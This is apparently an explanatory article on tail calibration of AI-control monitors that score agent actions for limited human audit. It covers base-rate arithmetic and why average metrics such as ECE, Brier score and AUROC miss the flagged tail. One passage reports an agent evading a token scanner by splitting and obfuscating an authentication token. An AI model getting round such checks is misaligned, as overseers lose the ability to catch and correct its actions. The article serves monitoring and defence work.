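# Tail calibration of AI monitors that can send only a few actions to human audit

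## Monitors, suspicion scores and audit budgets

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop: it reads a task, calls a tool such as a code interpreter or an email program, reads the result and calls the next tool. A busy deployment produces far more actions than people can check, so developers run a second system, a monitor, beside the agent. The monitor gives each action a suspicion score, which rises with the likelihood that the action is harmful, and people audit only the few actions with the highest scores. These scores form the tail, the thin upper end of the score distribution, where perhaps one action in ten thousand falls. Tail calibration concerns how accurately they reflect the likelihood of harm. Operators of intrusion alarms faced the same problem long before AI agents existed, and the basic arithmetic comes from their field.

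### From action to audit

Suppose an agent looks after a company's servers and issues a command that copies a database backup to a storage address outside the company's network. A monitor receives this action, along with as much of the preceding transcript as the monitor's designers chose to include, and returns a score. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) defines a monitor by which part of the transcript it receives, when it runs, and the function that turns its input into a score. In the paper's tests of 17 monitor configurations, the score is the mean of several samples and lies between 1 and 10. If the samples for the backup command were 9, 9, 10, 9 and 9, its score would be 9.2.

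The scoring function can be an ordinary language model prompted to rate how suspicious the action is, or a trained classifier. Guard models such as Llama Guard 4, for instance, output "safe" or "unsafe" under a written policy, and the probability of "unsafe" can serve as the score. An activation probe instead takes as input the activations, the numbers the agent's own model computes as it processes text. Gao (2026) points out in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* that a probe reuses computation the model performs anyway and can return a score before a harmful action is complete.

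The operator sets a threshold, and any action that scores above it goes to human audit. If the threshold is 8.8, the backup command, which scored 9.2, joins the audit queue. An auditor opens the transcript, finds that the outside address belongs to a storage account the company opened last week, and closes the case as a false alarm. If the command had scored 8.5, nobody would have reviewed it. Auditors make mistakes, but the arithmetic here treats their verdicts as correct. AI control, the field that studies how to use AI models safely even if they work against their developers, uses the same combination of suspicion scores and limited audits.

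OpenAI runs a monitor of this kind on its own agents. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the company's limited internal use of a model that can work alone for very long periods. When a scanner blocked the model for outputting an authentication token, the model split the token into two fragments, obfuscated them and rejoined them at run time, so that the token never appeared in one piece. OpenAI paused access and built a monitor that reviews the whole trajectory, the sequence of actions so far, whereas earlier controls had judged each action separately. The new monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who examines the work and lets it continue if the alarm was false.

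OpenAI then replayed a small set of the internal settings in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged all the misses low-severity. The replay measured catches on a few known cases, and the post gives no false-alarm rate. OpenAI says the first version was deliberately conservative and that it has kept tuning the system to cut unnecessary interruptions.

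By late October OpenAI had several scorers in series. Its *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes, a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent and an automated investigation, followed by human response. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, OpenAI designed the probes to catch as much as possible and accepted some false alarms, and the later layers use more computing power on fewer cases. Human attention is still scarce. Diario TI's *Cómo vigilan OpenAI, Anthropic y Google DeepMind a sus propios agentes* (2026) reports that outside frontier training the alerts to people work only during office hours, and that OpenAI has switched them off for internal traffic of Codex, its coding agent.

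A chain of monitors can count as a single monitor when calculating how many actions reach human audit. If a probe forwards 1% of a million actions to a reviewer model, and the reviewer forwards 1% of those to a person, the person receives 100 actions. Harmful actions must also get through both stages, so if each stage forwards 70% of the harmful actions it receives, 49% of all harmful actions reach audit.

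### The rates

A small trial makes the vocabulary concrete. An operator runs 10,000 actions through a monitor, and 10 of them are harmful. The base rate, the share of all actions that are harmful, is 0.1%. The monitor flags 107 actions, 7 harmful and 100 benign. Four further rates follow:

- The flag rate, the share of all actions that the monitor flags, is 107 in 10,000, or 1.07%.
- The true-positive rate (TPR), the share of harmful actions that it flags, is 7 in 10, or 70%.
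- The false-positive rate (FPR), the share of benign actions that it flags, is 100 in 9,990, or about 1%.
- Precision, the share of flagged actions that are harmful, is 7 in 107, or about 6.5%.

People often confuse TPR and precision. Both have the same numerator, the 7 harmful actions that the monitor caught, but TPR divides it by the number of all harmful actions, and precision divides it by the number of all flagged actions. A monitor can therefore catch most harmful actions even when nearly all of its flags are false alarms.

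The threshold is a quantile of the suspicion scores. The 0.99 quantile is the value with 99% of the scores below it, so 9,900 of 10,000 scores fall below it and 100 above. An operator who can audit 100 of every 10,000 actions would set the threshold there. If the audits can wait until the end of the day, the operator can sort the scores and take the top 100. To flag actions while the agent is still working, the operator has to set the threshold in advance from earlier traffic and accept however many flags the new traffic produces.

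### A million actions and a hundred audits

A hypothetical deployment takes 1,000,000 actions a day, and its staff can review 100 of them, which is its audit budget. The flag rate is therefore 0.01%, and the threshold belongs at the 0.9999 quantile of the scores. One action every ten days is catastrophic, and the monitor flags half of the catastrophic actions, a TPR of 50%. These figures are illustrative, but their proportions are what make the problem hard.

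In twenty days, the agents take 20 million actions, two of which are catastrophic. The staff audit 2,000 actions, including one of the two catastrophic ones, so the precision is 1 in 2,000.

Bayes' rule gives the same answer in a form that works for any set of rates:

precision = (TPR × base rate) / (TPR × base rate + FPR × (1 − base rate))

The base rate is one in ten million, or 0.0000001. The numerator is 0.5 × 0.0000001 = 0.00000005, the share of all actions that are both harmful and flagged. The denominator is the share of all actions that are flagged, whether harmful or benign, so it equals the flag rate, 0.0001. Dividing the numerator by the denominator gives 0.0005, so one in 2,000 flagged actions is harmful. On an average day, 99.95 of the 100 flagged actions are benign, which puts the FPR at 0.009995%. When harm is this rare, the flag rate and the FPR are nearly equal.

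The audit budget fixes the flag rate, so precision equals the TPR multiplied by a constant, the base rate divided by the flag rate. Even a TPR of 100% would yield only one true alarm per 1,000 audits. For half of the alarms to be true at the present TPR, the FPR would have to fall to one in twenty million, or one false alarm every twenty days, the same rate as true alarms.

The audits are still worthwhile. If the staff picked their 100 actions a day at random, they would find a catastrophic one about every 100,000 days, or some 270 years. With the monitor, they find one every twenty days, which is 5,000 times as often. Since the staff will perform 100 audits a day either way, the figure worth improving is the TPR at that flag rate.

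### The base-rate argument

The classic statement of this arithmetic comes from computer security. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, begins with a medical test that is right 99% of the time for both sick and healthy people, and a disease that affects one person in 10,000. A patient who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, because false positives among the many healthy people far outnumber true positives. The base-rate fallacy is to judge a positive result by the test's accuracy and ignore how rare the condition is.

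Axelsson then imagines a small computer installation that produces 1,000,000 audit records a day and suffers two intrusions, each touching ten records, so the base rate is 20 in a million. Even if the detector catches every intrusion, its FPR must be about one in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. At an FPR of one in 1,000, there are 100 false alarms a day and two true ones, if ten records count as one event, as Axelsson assumes. Precision is then about 2%. He concludes that the FPR limits such a system, because even quite large changes in the detection rate change precision only a little.

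His 100 alarms a day happen to match the audit budget of the million-action deployment. Precision is about forty times lower in that deployment because catastrophic actions are twenty times rarer than his intrusions and the monitor misses half of them.

Two parts of Axelsson's argument need some care when applied to AI agents. He believed, without measurements, that a security officer with so many false alarms would learn to ignore them all. The worry is plausible for an auditor who on average closes 1,999 harmless cases before meeting a harmful one. Axelsson also observed that the absence of an alarm is almost always correct, whatever the detection rate, and saw no cause for concern in that. This is less reassuring when the missed actions are catastrophic. In the million-action deployment, about one unflagged action in twenty million is harmful, compared with one in ten million if there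 were no monitor. Both rates are tiny because harm is rare, but one catastrophic action still passes without an audit every twenty days.

A monitor's precision depends on its traffic as well as on the monitor itself. Berlin (2026), in *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production*, explains that in security software generally, the FPR depends only on the scores of benign cases, while precision also depends on the share of cases that are positive. Berlin tested a fraud detector on credit-card transactions, 0.17% of which were fraudulent, and it caught 83% of the fraud at an FPR of 0.1%. By Bayes' rule, about 59% of its alarms would be real. If one case in ten million were bad and the detector kept the same detection rate and FPR, only about one alarm in 12,000 would be real.

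| Setting | Base rate | TPR | FPR | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trial of 10,000 actions | 0.1% | 70% | 1% | 6.5% |
| Credit-card fraud detector | 0.17% | 83% | 0.1% | 59% |
| Intrusion alarms, one false alarm a day | 0.002% | 100% | 0.001% | 67% |
| Intrusion alarms, 100 false alarms a day | 0.002% | 100% | 0.1% | 2% |
| Million-action deployment | 0.00001% | 50% | 0.01% | 0.05% |

Benchmarks overstate precision because their builders need plenty of harmful cases to study. In one part of the benchmark by Pramod and colleagues, 582 of 1,165 transcripts are harmful. A monitor with a TPR of 50% and an FPR of 0.01% would have a precision of 99.98% on such an even mixture, but the same monitor would have a precision of 0.05% in the million-action deployment. Pramod and colleagues avoid this problem by reporting the TPR at a fixed FPR instead of F1, a common score that depends on precision.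 However, they allow an FPR of up to 10%. At that rate, a monitor would send about 100,000 of a million daily actions to audit, a thousand times the budget, and its TPR could be much lower at an FPR of 0.01%.

The results developers have published fit the arithmetic. Diario TI reports that a Google DeepMind prototype reviewed about a million tasks by coding agents. According to the company, most of the flagged events came from misunderstandings or an overeager agent and showed no adversarial intent.

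### Scores as probabilities

Suspicion scores do not have to be probabilities for an audit threshold to work. A 9.2 on a scale from 1 to 10 does not mean a 92% chance of harm. The threshold uses only the order of the scores, so an operator who squared every score and the threshold would still audit the same actions.

Ordinary probability calibration makes scores match observed frequencies. If a monitor's scores are calibrated, about 2% of all the actions that receive a score of 0.02 are harmful, or about 10 out of 500. Developers usually calibrate them by fitting a curve from raw scores to observed frequencies on labelled examples. Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve, and isotonic regression fits a step function that never decreases.

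In the million-action deployment, calibrated scores for the hundred flagged actions would average 0.0005. A monitor that gave all of them 0.9 would overstate the danger by a factor of 1,800 and still send the right hundred actions to audit. The overstatement would matter to anyone who used the scores as probabilities, for example to decide whether another hundred audits would be worth the money or whether an alarm justifies stopping the agent. It would barely raise the expected calibration error, the usual summary of gaps between predicted and observed frequencies, because that measure averages over all one million actions and only one in 10,000 is flagged.

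## Why average metrics hardly register the flagged actions

The flagged actions barely affect expected calibration error (ECE) because it averages over all actions, and only a few are flagged. The Brier score and log loss, two other common measures, also average over all actions. AUROC, which measures how well a monitor ranks actions, averages over thresholds instead, and nearly all of those thresholds would flag far more actions than the staff can review. Researchers have proposed several fixes for ECE, but most need more harmful cases than the tail contains.

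### The most the tail can add to ECE

To compute ECE, an evaluator divides the range from 0 to 1 into bins, often ten of equal width, and places each action in the bin that contains its score. The gap in a bin is the difference between the mean score there and the share of its actions that turned out harmful. Matsubara, Tax and colleagues (2023), in *TCE*, write ECE as a weighted sum of these gaps, where N is the number of all cases and N_b the number in bin b:

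ECE = Σ (N_b / N) × |harmful share in bin b − mean score in bin b|

Suppose 200 of 10,000 actions fall in the bin from 0.2 to 0.3, with a mean score of 0.25, and 30 of them are harmful. The harmful share is 0.15, the gap is 0.10, and the bin adds 0.02 × 0.10 = 0.002 to ECE.

A group that makes up a share q of all cases can add at most q to ECE, whether it fills a bin or shares one with other cases. Multiplying a bin's gap by its number of cases, N_b, gives the absolute value of a sum in which each case contributes its outcome (1 for harmful, 0 for benign) minus its score. No case can change that sum by more than 1. The flagged actions are 0.01% of all cases, so they can add at most 0.0001 to ECE.

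Suppose the earlier monitor, which gives the hundred flagged actions a score of 0.9, gives all other actions 0. Only 0.05% of the flagged actions are harmful, so they add 0.0001 × (0.9 − 0.0005), or about 0.00009, to the monitor's ECE. A blank monitor that scores every action 0 has an ECE equal to the base rate, one in ten million. This is 900 times lower, even though the blank monitor catches no harmful actions. On the nine days out of ten when no catastrophic action occurs, its measured ECE is exactly zero.

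A calibrated monitor would give the same hundred actions 0.0005 and the rest 0.00000005, and its ECE would be zero in the long run. A monitor that gives every action the base rate would also have zero ECE in the long run, even though it cannot rank any action above another.

Real monitors rarely score ordinary actions so close to zero, which hides the tail further. If ordinary benign actions average 0.01, they add about 0.01 to ECE, a hundred times the flagged actions' maximum contribution. A developer might retrain such a monitor and lower the ordinary scores to 0.001 but raise the flagged ones from 0.05 to 0.9. ECE would fall from 0.01 to about 0.001, and the developer would record an improvement.

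For some purposes, the second version would be an improvement. An operator who adds up the scores to estimate how many harmful actions occur in a day would get about 10,000 from the first version and about 1,100 from the second, when the true figure is 0.1. ECE suits uses like this, where every score affects the result. Matsubara and colleagues give the example of online advertising, where the bid for each advert depends on the predicted chance of a click. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (Lane, 2025) adds the case of combining the outputs of several systems. ECE is also quick to compute, and the accompanying reliability diagram, which plots harmful share against mean score, shows at which scores a model is overconfident. An audit threshold, however, depends only on the order of the scores near the top.

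### Brier score and log loss

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the monitor's score and the outcome, so lower is better. Each squared difference is at most 1, so the flagged actions again add at most 0.0001. The overconfident monitor has a Brier score of 0.000081, and the blank monitor has 0.0000001. The calibrated monitor catches half of the catastrophic actions, but its Brier score is only 0.025% lower than the blank monitor's.

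Meteorologists found this weakness when forecasting rare weather. *The problem with the Brier score* (Jewson, 2018) compares forecasts of zero and one in 400 for an event with a true probability of one in 1,000. The zero forecast gets the better Brier score, even though the event does sometimes happen. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (Serafini, Naylor and colleagues, 2021) gives the general rule for events with a probability below one half: a forecast of zero beats any forecast above twice the true probability. This is because the expected penalty grows with the square of the forecast's distance from the true probability, and any forecast above twice that probability is further from it than zero is. For the flagged actions, 0.05% of which are harmful, any score above 0.001 would get a worse Brier score than a score of zero would.

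Log loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the monitor gave to what happened. Jewson recommends a score of this type because it depends on ratios between probabilities, and *Probabilistic forecasts of extreme heatwaves using convolutional neural networks* (2022) also calls it better suited to rare events. The blank monitor scores harmful actions 0, so the first catastrophic action gives it an infinite loss and rules it out.

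The constant monitor is a harder comparison because it never assigns a probability of 0 or 1. Its expected log loss is 0.00000171 per action, and the calibrated monitor's is 23% lower, at 0.00000132. Log loss therefore registers the difference between the two monitors, which is 0.025% by Brier score.

That advantage depends on very few actions. Over twenty days with two catastrophic actions, the constant monitor's total loss is about 34.2. If the calibrated monitor flags one of the two, as it does on average, its total is 26.4. One time in four it will flag neither, for a total of 35.6, slightly worse than the constant monitor's. Serafini and colleagues report the same difficulty in comparing earthquake forecasts by likelihood, where a few observations can unduly influence the result.

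Ordinary actions can also dominate log loss. If their losses average 0.01, they total about 10,000 a day, compared with about 230 for a hundred benign actions scored 0.9. Like ECE, log loss evaluates probabilities, which are not needed to choose actions for audit. Suppose the overconfident monitor scored its unflagged actions 0.00000005 instead of 0 to avoid an infinite loss. Its log loss would still be about 135 times that of the constant monitor, although it sends the right hundred actions to audit.

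### AUROC as an average over thresholds

AUROC, the probability that a random harmful action scores above a random benign one, depends only on the order of the scores. The overconfident and calibrated monitors both have an AUROC of about 0.75 if the catastrophic actions they miss rank no higher than ordinary actions. The blank monitor has an AUROC of 0.5. AUROC therefore compares the three monitors more fairly than ECE does.

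AUROC is also the area under the curve that plots TPR against FPR as the threshold falls, so it equals the average TPR over all FPRs from 0 to 1. The million-action deployment works at an FPR of about 0.01%, and the part of the curve up to that point can contribute at most 0.0001 to the area. A monitor that ranks every catastrophic action just below the top 0.01% of benign ones has an AUROC of 0.9999. With a hundred audits a day, it catches none of the catastrophic actions, while the monitor with an AUROC of 0.75 catches half.

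*Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) makes this argument about privacy attacks that try to determine whether a given example was in a model's training data. The paper observes that false positive rates above 50% are useless to a practical attacker but account for more than half of the area under the ROC curve.

Carlini and colleagues tested a simple attack on an image classifier trained on 25,000 images, with another 25,000 held out. The attack labels an image as a training example if the classifier's loss on it is low, and it was right 60% of the time. But at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, its true-positive rate was zero. Of the 1% of images with the lowest loss, which the attack was most confident were training examples, only 48% had been in the training data. The attack's good average came from images with high loss. It correctly labelled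 all of the 1% with the highest loss as held out.

They recommend reporting the TPR at a fixed low FPR, such as 0.1% or 0.001%, and plotting the whole curve on logarithmic axes to make the low end visible. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) describes a growing consensus in the field for TPR at low FPR over average accuracy. The recommendation also applies to monitors, since auditors too see only the most confident positives. Partial AUC, which averages over low FPRs only, is an intermediate measure. Measuring TPR at a low FPR requires a large test set, because even with 25,000 benign cases, a single false positive gives an FPR of 0.004%.

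TPR at a fixed FPR measures how useful a monitor is to its auditors, but not whether its scores are calibrated. The repaired versions of ECE try to measure that.

### Other bins and other weights

Lane counts 82 calibration metrics for classifiers and object detectors. Several of them change the way ECE forms its bins or weights them.

Adaptive calibration error (ACE) puts an equal number of cases in each bin, which avoids ECE's problem that some bins hold so few cases that their harmful share is mostly noise. But with ten bins, the hundred flagged actions share the top bin with 99,900 others, where overstated scores can cancel out understated ones. Isolating them would take 10,000 bins, each with a weight of one in 10,000, so the flagged actions could still add at most 0.0001 to ACE. Strong, Men and Noble (2024), in *Trustworthy and Practical AI for Healthcare*, similarly object that when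 positives are rare, most equal-count bins contain only negatives.

Maximum calibration error (MCE) is the largest gap in any bin, without weighting by bin size. For the overconfident monitor it is about 0.9, which exposes the problem. But a bin with only one or two cases can determine the result. Matsubara and colleagues computed MCE for a well-calibrated model on test sets of different sizes and got 0.10 with 6,000 cases, 0.90 with 30,000 and 0.09 with 60,000. A deliberately miscalibrated model also got 0.90 with 30,000 cases, so MCE could not distinguish the two models at that size. Equal-count bins reduced the calibrated model's MCE at 30,000 cases to 0.016, but they hide the tail again by grouping it with many other cases.

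Strong and colleagues propose a compromise between ECE's weights and equal weights. With M bins, the weight of bin b is

(1 − γ) × N_b / N + γ / M

With γ set to 0.3 and M to 10, every bin has a weight of at least 0.03. The metric was tested on a language model that reads spinal MRI reports for signs of narrowing, using 540 examples from a dataset in which about 95% of labels are negative. One version of the model had an ECE of 0.01, an ACE of 0.05 and an imbalance-weighted ECE of 0.08, so the new weights made errors among the rarer high scores more visible.

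In the million-action deployment, the same weights would raise the overconfident monitor's error from 0.00009 to 0.027. A single benign action with a score of 0.95, alone in its bin, would add slightly more, 0.0285, so the metric would be nearly the same for one stray score as for a hundred. The choice of bins also matters, because flagged actions given a score of 0.05, a hundredfold overstatement, would fall into the lowest bin with everything else.

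Yu, Cohen and colleagues (2024) weight by class instead in *Explain then Rank*. They work on search engines, where each document has a relevance grade from 0 to 3 and most grades are low. One of their models had scores clustered at the low end but a better ECE (0.123) than a model that used the whole scale (0.134). Their class-balanced ECE, which computes the error separately for the documents of each grade and takes the mean, reversed the order of the two models.

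Class-balanced ECE treats harmful and benign actions as separate classes. Among harmful actions the harmful share is always 1, so the error for that class is 1 minus the mean score. The blank monitor gets 0.5, which is rightly poor. But the calibrated monitor gets 0.4999, because its score of 0.0005 is far from 1. The overconfident monitor gets a better result, 0.275. For events this rare, the metric measures how far apart the two classes' scores are, and exaggerated scores improve the result.

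The long-run values for the three monitors are as follows. Lower is better for every measure except TPR and AUROC.

| Measure | Overconfident | Blank | Calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPR with 100 audits a day | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| AUROC | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| ECE | 0.00009 | 0.0000001 | 0 |
| ACE, ten bins | 0.00009 | 0.0000001 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.000081 | 0.0000001 | 0.0000001 |
| Log loss | infinite | infinite | 0.0000013 |
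| MCE | 0.9 | 0.0000001 | 0 |
| Imbalance-weighted ECE | 0.027 | 0.00000007 | 0 |
| Class-balanced ECE | 0.275 | 0.5 | 0.4999 |

### The test-based calibration error

Matsubara and colleagues replace ECE's gap between scores and observed frequencies with a statistical test. For each score in a bin, a binomial test determines whether the outcomes in that bin would be improbable if the score were the true probability. The test-based calibration error (TCE) is the percentage of scores that fail this test at the 5% level. TCE is better suited to rare positives than ECE, which gives the gap between 0.01 and 0.0001 about the same weight as the gap between 0.50 and 0.49, even though 0.01 is 100 times as large as 0.0001.

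A demonstration of the fault used a simple model trained on synthetic data and tested on 6,000 cases. In some tests, the share of positives differed from that in training, which made the model's probabilities wrong by a known amount.

| Positives in training | Positives in test | ECE | TCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.0138 | 7.3% |
| 50% | 40% | 0.0963 | 96.1% |
| 50% | 60% | 0.1097 | 98.8% |
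| 1% | 1% | 0.0017 | 3.4% |
| 1% | 0% | 0.0094 | 95.5% |
| 1% | 2% | 0.0139 | 92.3% |

The model that predicted about 1% for an event that never happened had a lower ECE than the well-calibrated model on balanced data, but TCE clearly separated the two.

Real datasets with few positives gave similar results. On one set of web pages, five types of model had ECEs between 0.004 and 0.023, which would normally count as good calibration, but their TCEs ranged from 40% to 99.7%. On an abalone dataset, a random forest had the best ECE, 0.0127, but 34% of its predictions failed the test, compared with only 3.8% for a neural network with an ECE of 0.0167. In both datasets most predictions fell into a single ECE bin, so ECE mostly compared the average prediction with the overall share of positives.

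These datasets still have a far higher share of positives than an agent deployment, and TCE also hardly registers the flagged actions. It is a percentage of all scores, so the flagged actions can add at most 0.01 percentage points. In the paper's default settings, each bin also holds at least a twentieth of the cases. That is 50,000 actions in a day's traffic, so the hundred flagged ones would not get their own bin. The blank monitor, whose scores all fall in one bin, would have a TCE of 0% on nine days out of ten and 100% on the day of a catastrophic action.

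The test also needs enough cases in each bin. When Matsubara and colleagues repeated the shift from 50% to 40% positives with smaller test sets, TCE fell from 92% with 3,000 cases to 14% with 600 and to zero with 60. Very large samples create the opposite problem. Lane points out that with enough data a test will always reject perfect calibration, because no real model matches its data exactly. In the million-action deployment, the test would find trivial errors among the ordinary actions, where it has plenty of data, and miss serious ones among the flagged actions. A day's hundred audits will contain no harmful action 95% of the time if the true rate is 0.0005, and 61% of the time if it is 0.005, so finding none in a day barely helps distinguish the two rates.

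### Averaging over the top scores only

Strong and colleagues also discuss ECE@k%, an earlier metric that computes ECE over only the k% of cases with the highest scores. They consider it inadequate for their medical system because it ignores all other predictions, but ignoring them is an advantage for an audit queue. With k set to 0.01, the metric covers exactly the flagged actions, and the overconfident monitor's error is 0.9 instead of 0.00009.

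An error that large would show in the first day's audits. Smaller errors take longer to detect, because restricting the average removes the dilution but adds no harmful cases. If the true rate is 0.0005, the staff would expect to find one harmful action in 2,000 audits over twenty days. Scores of 0.005 would imply ten, so finding only one would be strong evidence that the scores were too high. Scores of 0.001 would imply two, and the staff could not tell that error from chance.

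## What it means for a score to be calibrated in the tail

A score can be calibrated in the tail in at least three senses. The highest scores can be accurate probabilities of harm. They can also be accurate measures of how rare such scores are among benign actions. Forecasters of quantities such as rainfall use a third sense, in which the forecast is accurate about how often the quantity exceeds a high level and by how much. A monitor can be calibrated in one sense and badly wrong in another, and some audit arrangements need none of these kinds of calibration.

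### Probabilities above a threshold

Let S be a monitor's score, read as a probability of harm, and let Y be the outcome, 1 for a harmful action and 0 for a benign one. The scores are calibrated above a threshold t if

mean of S among actions with S ≥ t = share of those actions with Y = 1

In the million-action deployment, one flagged action in 2,000 is harmful, so a monitor is calibrated in the tail if its scores for flagged actions average 0.0005. The overconfident monitor's scores of 0.9 are too high by 0.8995.

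Errors can cancel in this average. Suppose each of a day's hundred flagged actions has a true probability of 0.0005, but the monitor gives fifty of them 0.0009 and the other fifty 0.0001. The mean score is 0.0005, which is correct. If the operator raises t until only the fifty higher-scored actions remain, the mean score rises to 0.0009 but the true probability is still 0.0005. Calibration in the tail therefore requires the equation to hold at every threshold from t upwards.

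Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues (2025), in *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?*, turn this idea into a metric called cutoff calibration error:

cutoff calibration error = largest value, over all score intervals I, of |mean over all cases of (Y − S) × 1[S in I]|

The term 1[S in I] is 1 when the score S is inside the interval I and 0 otherwise. The rule "audit everything that scores at least t" corresponds to the interval from t to 1. The motivating example is a doctor who rarely needs to distinguish a 73% risk from a 74% risk but must know whether a patient's risk is above the 80% threshold for immediate attention. Evaluators can provably estimate the metric reliably from data, which is not true of ECE in general. A low value also limits how much a decision-maker could gain by rescaling the scores without changing their order.

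Both results are weak for very small groups because the metric, like ECE, averages over all cases. The overconfident monitor's error is again only about 0.00009. The guarantee about decisions is that rescaling could reduce the loss per action by at most twice that error, where a missed harmful action adds a loss of at most 1. That limit comes to 180 a day, far more than the 0.1 a day that would be lost by missing every catastrophic action. An operator has to divide the error by the share of flagged actions to see it.

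### Rarity among benign actions

FPR calibration leaves the probability of harm aside. For a raw score s, define

p(s) = share of benign actions with a score of at least s

A monitor is FPR-calibrated if the number it reports is p(s), or a fixed function of p(s). Suppose 100 of every million benign actions score 9.2 or more. The command that copied a database backup scored 9.2, so its p would be 0.0001.

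Berlin fits this mapping using only benign scores and reports the result on a logarithmic scale. A calibrated score of 0.5 corresponds to an FPR of 0.1%, 0.7 to 0.01%, and 0.85 to 0.001%, so the backup command would get 0.7. Different responses can use different thresholds on the same scale, such as a block at one score and an alert at a lower one.

Calibration here maps scores to false positive rates (FPRs), so a calibrated score of 0.7 does not mean a 70% chance of harm. The chance of harm also depends on the true positive rate (TPR) and the base rate. If catastrophic actions became ten times as common, scores that had been accurate probabilities would be about ten times too low. The FPR mapping would stay correct because benign actions had not changed.

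FPR calibration also doesn't measure how much harm a monitor catches. A monitor that scored every action uniformly at random between 0 and 1 would be easy to calibrate perfectly, but a threshold of 0.9999 would flag 0.01% of harmful actions, the same share as benign ones. Berlin treats calibration and detection separately. Calibration fixes the FPR at each threshold, and developers choose between models by comparing TPR at a fixed FPR.

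### Forecasts of a quantity

A weather service forecasts amounts, so its tail consists of extreme outcomes, whereas a monitor's tail consists of high scores. Allen, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts*, define calibration for extreme outcomes. Each forecast is a whole distribution F, where F(y) is the predicted probability that the outcome Y will be at most y. They impose two conditions as the level t rises towards the highest possible outcome:

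- Occurrence: the outcome exceeds t as often as the forecasts predict, so P(Y > t) / mean of (1 − F(t)) approaches 1.
- Severity: when the outcome exceeds t, the size of the excess follows the predicted distribution. With Z = (F(Y) − F(t)) / (1 − F(t)), the probability that Z ≤ u, given that Y > t, approaches u for every u between 0 and 1.

Suppose a service gives a 1% chance of more than 15 mm of rain on each of 1,000 days. If that much rain falls on ten of the days, the total matches the forecasts. If it falls on twenty, the occurrence ratio is 2. Suppose the forecasts also give a 0.25% chance of more than 30 mm. On a day with exactly 30 mm, Z is (0.9975 − 0.99) / 0.01 = 0.75. Over many days with more than 15 mm, the values of Z should spread evenly between 0 and 1. If they cluster near 1, the heavy rain is heavier than predicted.

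A forecast can meet either condition and fail the other. If a service halved its forecast probability of exceeding each level from 15 mm up, it would still describe the excesses correctly, but its occurrence ratio would be 2. Allen and colleagues construct the opposite case, a forecaster who predicts mild and extreme conditions in the right proportions but at the wrong times. High levels occur as often as predicted on average, but each extreme outcome is far above what was forecast for that occasion, so Z moves towards 1.

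Ordinary calibration of such forecasts requires F(Y) to spread evenly between 0 and 1 over all cases. Allen and colleagues give an example that passes this check and fails in the tail. The outcome is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. A coin toss decides whether the forecaster issues a low forecast, uniform between −1 and 1, or a high one, uniform between 0 and 2. Under the low forecast F(Y) always lies between 0.5 and 1, and under the high forecast between 0 and 0.5. Together the values cover the whole range evenly, so the two biases cancel. They do not cancel near the top:

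| Level t | True chance of exceeding t | Low forecast | High forecast | Mean forecast | Occurrence ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.3 | 0.33 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.505 | 0.255 | 0.04 |

The severity condition fails too. The high forecast covers outcomes up to 2, so when the true outcome is just below 1, Z is close to 0 under that forecast. As t approaches 1, the probability that Z ≤ u approaches 1/2 + u/2. For u = 0.5 that is 75%, compared with 50% for a calibrated forecast.

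The same problem appears in real forecasts. Allen and colleagues examined 81,548 one-day rain forecasts for 112 stations in central Europe and compared two statistical corrections. One assumed that rainfall follows a logistic distribution, and the other assumed a generalised extreme value (GEV) distribution, which statisticians developed for extremes. The logistic version was about 1% more accurate by the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which averages the Brier score over all rainfall levels. But its tails were too light, and it clearly failed statistical tests of both conditions at 10 and 15 mm. The GEV version did much better, although its p-value for occurrence at 15 mm was a borderline 0.04.

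A result by Brehmer and Strokorb, which Allen and colleagues extend, explains why the average score did not reveal the problem. A score is proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the true distribution. For any proper score, mixing a tiny amount of a heavier-tailed distribution into the true one can produce a forecast with a completely different tail but almost the same expected score.

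### What carries over to harmful actions

In the million-action deployment an action is either catastrophic or not. There is no excess to measure, so the severity condition has no counterpart. The occurrence condition does, once the operator restricts it to high scores:

occurrence ratio = number of harmful actions with S ≥ t / sum of the scores of all actions with S ≥ t

This is the first definition, probability calibration above t, written as a ratio. For rare harm, the ratio is easier to interpret than the difference. If the monitor gives each of 2,000 flagged actions a score of 0.005 and one of them is harmful, the difference is only 0.0045, but the ratio is 0.1, meaning the monitor overstates the risk tenfold. If a monitor predicted an amount, such as the number of customer records an action would expose, both original conditions would apply.

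The occurrence condition can also be applied to benign actions alone, which gives FPR calibration in the tail. The forecast is then a distribution fitted to earlier benign suspicion scores, used to predict the score of the next benign action. If that distribution implies 100 benign actions a day above the threshold and 150 arrive, the occurrence ratio is 1.5. Allen and colleagues prove that when every case gets the same forecast, as it does here, an occurrence ratio that is correct in the limit implies the severity condition and therefore tail calibration.

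### The forecaster's dilemma

The severity condition covers only cases in which the extreme event happened, so on its own it is a poor way to judge forecasts. If only disasters count, "always predicting calamity becomes a worthwhile strategy", as Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) warn in *Forecaster's Dilemma*. They observe that public debate usually judges forecasts this way. After the L'Aquila earthquake of 2009, which killed 309 people, for example, an Italian court convicted six scientists of manslaughter for failing to warn the public. Italy's Supreme Court acquitted them in 2015.

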